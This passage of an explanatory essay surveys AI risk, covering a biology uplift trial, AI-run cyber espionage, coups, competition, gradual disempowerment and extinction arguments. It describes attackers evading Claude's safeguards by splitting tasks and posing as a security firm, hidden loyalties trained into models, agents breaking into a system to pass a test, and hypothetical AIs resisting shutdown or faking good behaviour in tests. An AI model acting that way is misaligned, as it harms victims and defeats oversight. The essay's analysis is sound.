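The minus sign in the third row is very weak evidence that AI reduced success, because one more success in the AI group would have nearly erased it. With nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for far more successes. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

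After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. If the baseline chance of success is 6.6%, AI would raise it to about 8.7%, a gain of about two percentage points, with an interval from a two-point loss to a nine-point gain.

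Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI progressed further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked and grew cells successfully about six days sooner, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

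This result is evidence against the mid-2025 claim that chatbots could turn novices into virologists, but it is much weaker evidence about late 2026. The models are more than a year old, and participants got GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. In some respects the participants had an easier task than a real attacker would, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. But a real attacker might have more than the trial's eight weeks, or might, unlike the participants, be a trained biologist who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

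### Attacks on computers

Evidence from cybercrime is stronger, because the model can do much of the work itself and the attack requires no manual skill. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty companies and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

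People chose the targets and built the software around Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80–90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not exist or presented public information as a secret discovery. Still, it did more or less what its users wanted, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which attacked a target that nobody had assigned to them.

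The case is good evidence that AI can run most of an intrusion, but weaker evidence that AI made this one possible. The 80–90% figure measures the share of the work AI did, not how much it added to what the attackers could do. A state intelligence service might have broken into the same few organisations with its own staff, though Anthropic says a human team would have taken vastly longer. Anthropic is also the only source for the figure, and it recommended Claude to defenders in the same announcement.

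In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the threat its user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential damage. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample is also unrepresentative, because they picked accounts with enough detail to classify.

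More important for the misuse argument, they found only a weak correlation (0.28) between a user's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score. If AI mainly helped experts, one would expect a closer relationship. Most users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used the model to move through a network after breaking in, and those 54 had unusually high risk scores.

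Individual cases support this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. A report of the same title, published a year later (2026), describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations and extortionists who accessed the data of about 200 companies through one software supplier. CyberScoop also describes a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for exploiting software flaws.

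According to Anthropic, the method of the 2025 espionage campaign has since spread to every type of attacker it investigated, and the sophistication of an operation no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Brundage and colleagues had predicted that more people would be able to carry out attacks and that attacks would become harder to trace. The September 2026 cases also include state propaganda and systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents, which fall under what Brundage and colleagues classed as political threats. So far there is less evidence of misuse in their physical category, although The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* also mentions attempts to use Claude for weapons software.

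This evidence all comes from one company that studies its own customers and publishes the cases it finds most notable. It cannot see people who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, or customers who hid their misuse from it. AISI's tests on simulated networks avoid that problem because they measure what a model can do, whether or not a criminal has tried it. But they can't measure how often criminals will try or how well real defences will work.

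### Thresholds and restricted models

AI companies use uplift to decide how tightly to guard a model. They set thresholds of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, include the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, or to remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks.

Companies often have to choose safeguards before they know how much a model would help someone cause harm. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. A month later Hong and colleagues gave novices the same model without its classifiers and found no clear gain on the core tasks. This finding doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because Anthropic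 had to decide before the trial and the results did not rule out a large effect.

Restrictions on cyber security have since tightened. Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was studying the offensive abilities of its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public. On its other advanced models, Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited requests as they arrive and sends work that could serve either attack or defence through a user verification programme. By September it had also put stronger limits on biological research in its latest models, WDBO reported.

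Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, and says the models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to do harmful work. The safeguards may explain the finding, but it could also be that attackers who can already get what they need from a cheaper, less guarded model have little reason to try a restricted one.

### States, insiders and leaders

Thresholds and filters are designed on the assumption that a customer is the threat and the company will guard against it, so they are less suited to cases where the misuser runs the company, works there, or governs the country where it operates. Brundage and colleagues defined harm from the victim's point of view, which matters in these cases because a government that tracks dissidents will usually call it policing.

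*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines an extreme form of misuse, the use of AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall or leak. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer willing people, and this check on tyranny would weaken.

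Davidson and co-authors describe several ways someone could use AI to stage a coup. A head of state could commission military systems that obey him rather than the law. An insider at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and government offices and armed forces might later adopt the model without noticing. Or a few executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop weapons and break into computers while everyone else had weaker tools. The proposed defences include rules against helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving more than one group access to advanced systems.

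There is no case of such a coup to study, so the argument relies on history and on a forecast that AI will be able to replace large numbers of people in armies and ministries. The history is convincing, since soldiers who refused orders have ended more than one coup, but the forecast is much less certain.

Even so, the argument exposes a conflict within the misuse view. Keeping the most capable model away from the public makes sense if the danger is a lone terrorist, but it gives the company's own leadership or its government a private advantage if they are the ones who would misuse it. Sharing access with outside auditors and several branches of government would ease the conflict, but each new user might also leak or abuse the model.

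### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that much of the effort to prevent misuse is misdirected. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), they argued that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. They compared making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

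Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is fraudulent email. A typical message mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link. Nothing in the text is malicious, because the harm lies in the linked page, which the model is not shown. A model that refused to write such messages would have to refuse to write ordinary email too. They make a similar point about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be ones any biologist might ask. They also point out that misleading people doesn't require false statements, so a truthful model could still help a propagandist.

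Some researchers want most defences against misuse at the point of attack, such as filters that scan email and lists of dangerous websites. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also think companies can monitor accounts more effectively than they can teach a model to refuse, because a person's purpose is easier to judge from hundreds of requests than from one.

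The 2025 espionage campaign supports both of their points. The attackers split their work into tasks that looked innocent and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Claude had been extensively trained to avoid harm, but it lacked the context to recognize that it was helping with espionage. Anthropic discovered the campaign by investigating suspicious activity, then banned the accounts.

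In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (May 2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He thought blanket statements that rule out either were unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor do not call work on models useless. Established engineering practice supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. McDermid, Jia and Habli point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds, while researchers working on frontier models typically study dangers that don't depend on any one application.

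Restricting the model makes most sense where later defences are weak. An email filter can stop a fraudulent message after it is written, but a new virus may infect many people before anyone has a vaccine. A developer can also accept more wrongful refusals in a narrow area of virology than in email, because far fewer people need the help. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not assisting an attacker. They are right about certainty, but a restriction that stops half of the attempts is still worth having. Verifying users partly answers their point about context, because a company can then allow a hospital's security team what it would refuse a stranger.

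Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because the developer can then no longer monitor accounts or verify users, and people can retrain the model to remove its refusals. They would decide such cases by marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing models and other tools, which applies the idea of uplift to release decisions. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in one area of cyber security, the automated discovery of software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview came two years later, and Guru and colleagues describe it as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anyone who wants to publish a model of similar ability would have to make the comparison again.

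## Harm from competition and incentives

Judging a new model by how much danger it adds to what is already available can fail even if every developer does so honestly. If five developers publish models one after another, each slightly more useful to criminals than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its own model added little, even though the total increase may be large. If one developer had held back, a rival would probably have taken the same step.

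Some people in AI safety expect much of the harm from AI to happen without a malfunction or anyone intending it. They accept that engineers can make systems more reliable and that companies can guard them better against misuse, but they worry that competition rewards companies for spending less time on both.

### The last step before the harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that people who sort harms into accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in a causal chain. They see the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it, and they propose more careful engineering, rules for users, or punishment. The chain is often much longer, and an earlier step may be easier to change.

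Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the outbreak of the First World War as a historical example. In 1914 Europe's armies travelled by train, on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On 1 August the German Kaiser wanted to send his army only against Russia, but his chief of staff told him that nobody could change the plan at such short notice. A country that saw its neighbour mobilising could not safely wait to find out whether the neighbour was bluffing. On one prominent interpretation, this rigidity helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though many of the decisions behind the war were defensive. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if they did contribute to the war, they did so while working as their builders intended.

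AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack. Some analysts fear that AI will help states find missiles and submarines that used to be safely hidden. A government that expected to lose its weapons would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The resulting war might not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this was.

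Competition can also shape how people build AI. Their main example of this is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed the vision system for failing to recognise her. Engineers had deliberately turned the braking system off because they were afraid that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects. Better vision software would not have removed these pressures.

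### Would changing one actor help?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a risk as structural if changing the behaviour of a single person or organisation would leave it about the same. The risk of a poisoning or an engineering accident, by contrast, falls sharply if the would-be poisoner loses interest or the careless engineer becomes careful. They compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

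A simplified example shows how one actor's caution can achieve little. Ten companies of equal size sell AI systems, and each decides whether to spend three months on safety checks before a release. A company that skips the checks reaches customers sooner and takes $5 million of business from the other nine. Skipping them also raises the chance of a serious accident by two percentage points, and an accident would cost each of the ten companies $50 million in lost trust.

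Skipping the checks earns a company $5 million and costs it $1 million in expected losses (2% of $50 million), a net gain of $4 million whatever the others do. Skipping also costs each of the other nine companies $1 million in expected losses, which the company that skips does not pay.

| Companies that skip | Chance of an accident (%) | Result for a company that checks ($ million) | Result for a company that skips ($ million) |
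|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – |
| One | 2 | −1.6 | +4 |
| Nine | 18 | −14 | −8.4 |
| All ten | 20 | – | −10 |

When all ten skip, their gains cancel out and each is $10 million worse off than if they had all checked. But a single company that went back to checking would lower the chance of an accident only from 20% to 18%, and it would lose another $4 million. All ten would benefit from a rule that bound everyone, such as a fine of more than $4 million for skipping, provided inspectors could catch every offender.

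Competition can sometimes promote safety. Many car buyers will pay extra for crash protection, so manufacturers compete to provide it. In the example, companies would no longer gain from skipping safety work if customers avoided those that did. But customers mainly look after themselves, and an AI accident may hurt people who never bought the product.

Within a country, legislatures and courts can change these incentives through regulation and liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the problem was harder between countries, because no higher authority governs them. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected his country to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. Adversaries who reason the same way may each build such weapons out of fear of the other. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took some hope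 from the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as evidence that rivals can cooperate when they see that they share a risk.

### A class of harm or a way of looking?

The one-actor test is hard to apply to the Uber crash because the result depends on whether the "actor" is a company or an employee. If Uber had left the emergency brake on, the woman would probably have survived, whatever its competitors were doing. But replacing one engineer might have changed nothing, because the next would have faced the same pressure.

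Structural risks may not form a separate class. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Whittlestone and a colleague, describes "structural" as mainly a perspective that people can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse. For example, researchers may publish a language model because their careers depend on publishing, and propagandists may then use it to spread falsehoods. The propagandists are misusing the model, but the researchers' incentives helped make it available to them.

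If Whittlestone is right, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk from AI is structural. It is more useful to ask how much changing people's incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. For self-driving cars, that would mean comparing stricter liability with better vision software.

The objection shows that not every harm fits into exactly one of three categories, but the idea of structural risk is still meaningful. Whittlestone also lists harms that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes well, because they don't require malice or incompetence. These include the loss of secure nuclear deterrents, the erosion of privacy as surveillance becomes more profitable, and monopolies that form because AI favours large firms.

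One of the post's two authors later commented that they had come to find the whole abstraction mostly confusing, because things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. The Uber crash clearly had mixed causes, and preventing another would mean dealing with both the engineers' decision and their reasons for making it. The AI researcher David Krueger has also criticized the word "accident".

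### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to society as a whole. It considers what would happen if companies, governments and individuals kept choosing AI over people for ordinary reasons, such as cost or convenience, until nobody needed people for much. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot by AI systems to take power, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

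Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, which limits how badly they can treat people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI took over most of these roles, people would lose both kinds of influence. AI systems might also become better than people at pursuing whatever harmful results the economy or the state already rewards.

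Companies serve consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour. A company that requires human approval for its decisions may lose to a faster competitor that doesn't, so even a reluctant manager has to do the same as the competitor. Wages might give little warning, because in a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete.

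Governments would face similar pressures, especially if they feared falling behind other countries. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and listen to them. Some governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and answer to them less, and the same might happen with a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Automated police and soldiers would also never refuse an order. Davidson and co-authors worry that a leader could use them to stage a coup, while Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens could lose influence without anyone planning it.

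Culture is a less familiar case. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and increasingly exchanged ideas with each other, a harmful idea could survive without human followers. People might also get more of their friendship, advice and news from AI because it would be patient, cheap and always available.

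Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state rescued people from a bad economy, for instance by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy to the state. People would have enough to eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say over their future. In the worst outcome, AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities, and humanity could die out.

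There is no direct evidence for this scenario, because it concerns a degree of automation that does not yet exist. The comparison with oil states gives it only partial support. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so a government's need for taxes does not alone determine how it treats its citizens. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, whereas the state that Kulveit and colleagues imagine would not.

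Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but neglect feedback that would restrain it. As a result, the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unlikely given history, because people interpret new technologies, organise for or against them, and sometimes change their course. He expects fear of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

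Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and resist. They expect rich AI companies to influence politics and public opinion, and AI-equipped states to stop protests before they become effective. Their argument is more persuasive about a late stage of the process than an early one. While governments still rely on human soldiers and companies on human customers, strikes and elections can work. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and about whether people would act while their lives still seemed to be improving. Jedlička's objection makes the process look less inevitable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

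### Racing and slowing down in 2026

Anthropic's safety rules provide some evidence that competition puts pressure even on a company that presents itself as careful. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's abilities, Anthropic pledged to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One careful company in ten barely lowers the chance of an accident, and a pause by a company that isn't ahead might likewise do little to slow the field, but this reasoning also allows Anthropic to keep selling new models.

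In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Amodei argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

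Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training. His plan, which he called "pacing the frontier" with a link to an open letter of that name, had three steps:

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's.
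2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Of the three steps, a company can take only the first alone, and Anthropic committed itself to it. The second may need help from governments, since competition law often forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will release products. The third depends on countries that distrust each other. Amodei himself wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that a slowdown would not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

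His rivals responded warmly but promised little. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

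The two governments that mattered most were hostile to the proposal. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it but President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both governments treated a slowdown as helping the other side, which is the difficulty Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described.

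At the end of November, Anthropic chose on its own to postpone the main training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 extra staff to safety and security work. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects continued. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself.

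OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI also said that pausing the training of its most capable models in September had come at a "real competitive cost".

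These statements alone are weak evidence, because a company that wants to keep building has a reason to blame the race. Anthropic also had a reason to look responsible, because it had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November. The companies' actions are more informative. Both slowed down without a law or a binding agreement, so competition does not make caution impossible.

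*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks this is a bad bargain if even the best company's safety practices are inadequate. He also says the promise of employee-like access for evaluators has only partly survived, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. This competitive motive weakens the one step companies could take by themselves.

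Amodei now wants federal legislation, including a waiting period before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successors. He suggests 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's own voluntary waiting period is 14 days, which he calls an experiment that may grow longer. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution the company would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic may have to wait for such a law, because his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside the company, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

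## The case for putting extinction and loss of control first

Some people would put human extinction and permanent loss of control ahead of the other harms that design flaws, misuse and competition might cause, because humanity could not recover from either. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) take this view, as do Bostrom, Hinton and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded in San Francisco in 2022.

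They differ widely on how likely such an outcome is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of more than 95% for Yudkowsky, more than 80% for Hendrycks and 10–20% for Hinton. They also differ on the cause. The Center for AI Safety worries about engineered pandemics and autonomous warfare as well as deceptive AI systems, while MIRI mainly fears a system that pursues goals of its own. The best-known argument for extinction risk is about such systems.

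### The argument

1. AI systems may come to surpass people at most of the things that bring power, such as science, planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Their goals may differ from ours.
3. Whatever a system's goal is, gaining power and resisting correction will usually help it reach that goal.
4. If such a system took control, people could not undo the loss.

Supporters of the first premise argue that nothing suggests human ability is an upper limit for machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design its successor, which could then design a better one. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement.

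Intelligence would not make such a system kind. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Training doesn't reliably produce the intended goal either. The cleaning robot, for example, learned to clear the floor and threw away a handbag. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow modern systems rather than design them, and so cannot inspect the systems' plans. They also expect that a system that can rewrite itself won't keep the goals its developers trained into it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

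Bostrom's standard example for the third premise is an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It bears nobody any ill will, but money, computers and metal would all help it make more paper clips, and it would make fewer if somebody switched it off. The Straits Times reports that Bengio likewise writes that a system may conclude it must stay on to achieve its goal. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Bostrom adds that people consist of useful atoms and depend on resources the system could use for something else. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test are a small real example of agents seeking access nobody had given them.

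The fourth premise is why people who hold this view do not want to rely on trial and error. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and engineers make the next aircraft safer. If an AI system took control, people would not be able to try again, and a clever system might fake good behaviour in tests until it was powerful enough to take control.

### Which premises the critics deny

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) doubts that AI will surpass people in every respect. He accepts that current systems can improve parts of their own machinery but sees no sign of a process that keeps going without people. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but never a functioning cell. He also asks what score a system could maximise to invent calculus.

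This is a reasonable objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but the extinction argument doesn't require one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that an AI becomes very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if not all of them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A system could be poor at inventing mathematical theories and still be better than any person at breaking into computers.

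LeCun mainly denies the premises about goals and power. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts his estimate of the risk below 0.01% and links it to a scenario named "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive and dominate, and that AI never had to evolve. But the paper-clip example doesn't require that drive, only a system that can work out what would help it pursue its goal. LeCun has a stronger case if developers can choose a system's goals well, because then it wouldn't matter how effectively the system pursued them. The incidents of 2026 suggest that developers cannot yet do this reliably.

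Other critics expect people to have a chance to correct early failures. Some forecasters in a 2026 survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, thought smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor question whether intelligence would give an AI system power, since people can limit what it has permission to do.

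### From a risk to a priority

Someone who accepts all four premises could still put another harm first. The usual argument against that ranking compares expected deaths, which are the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of people it would kill. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is 80 million expected deaths. By this measure, it is 80 times as bad as another harm from AI that is certain to kill one million people over the same period. The two would be equally bad if the chance of extinction were one in 8,000.

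But a funder also needs to know how many deaths her money would prevent. Suppose her budget could halve the certain harm and save 500,000 lives. If she spent it on extinction risk instead, the result would be:

*expected lives saved = chance of extinction × share of that risk removed × lives at stake*

The last two rows of the table also include 100 billion people who might be born over the next thousand years, at 100 million a year. A weight of 0.1 means ten of them count as much as one person alive today.

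| Chance of extinction (%) | Share of risk removed | Weight per future person | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 800,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 180,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1,080,000 |

Assuming a 1% chance of extinction and giving no weight to future people, the funder should choose work to prevent extinction if it would remove a hundredth of the risk, but not if it would remove only a thousandth. Nobody has measured how much of the risk such work would remove, and it could instead increase the risk. Concern about safety helped motivate the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many people who fear extinction now see the race between those companies as a cause of the danger.

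Effective altruists choose between causes in much this way, asking how large a problem is, how much extra work would help, and how many people already work on it. The last question strongly favoured AI safety while the field was very small. Its staff and funding have since grown so much that an extra dollar probably achieves less than it did then.

Longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time, gives future people a large weight. It developed within effective altruism and helps explain why so much of the movement's money went to AI. Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of the movement, put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI contributing about ten percentage points, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. In the table, removing a thousandth of a 1% risk does more good than preventing the certain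 harm only if each future person counts for at least 42% as much as a living one.

Many people reject such a weight. Extinction would prevent future people from being born, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. The philosopher David Thorstad also argues that if humanity faced a one-in-six risk in every century, it would last only about five more centuries on average, so surviving this one would gain less than longtermists suppose. Ord answers that the risk could fall sharply if humanity gets through the present period.

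The argument does not need longtermism, since four of the six rows ignore future people and two of those four still favour extinction work. But counting deaths doesn't measure the harm of a loss of control that leaves everyone alive. Somebody would have to decide how bad it is for people to live on without any say over their future.

### The 2023 statement and the warnings of September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors and other public figures signed it, including Bengio, Altman and Amodei. The statement made extinction risk a respectable concern, but it committed its signatories to very little. It did not mention a probability or a policy, and the word "alongside" is compatible with giving other problems equal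 attention. Klainerman finds it paradoxical that the signatories include some of the people pursuing the technology most aggressively.

The warnings of September 2026 were much more specific. Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate was his own, not Anthropic's, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

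Both were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and he thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

Other specialists supported them. Samuel Marks, who also works on safety at Anthropic, said that more senior employees of AI developers are generally more worried, according to Common Dreams. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

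Coxon's warning is hard to explain as marketing, though some people dismiss such warnings as a way to make AI sound powerful. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, which someone trying to damage it would be unlikely to volunteer. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but sincere experts can still be wrong about a technology that does not exist yet.

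Insiders who speak out are also a selected group. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented.

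### What surveys of experts found

The largest surveys avoid this problem in part by writing to everyone who has published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. The 1,321 who answered a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

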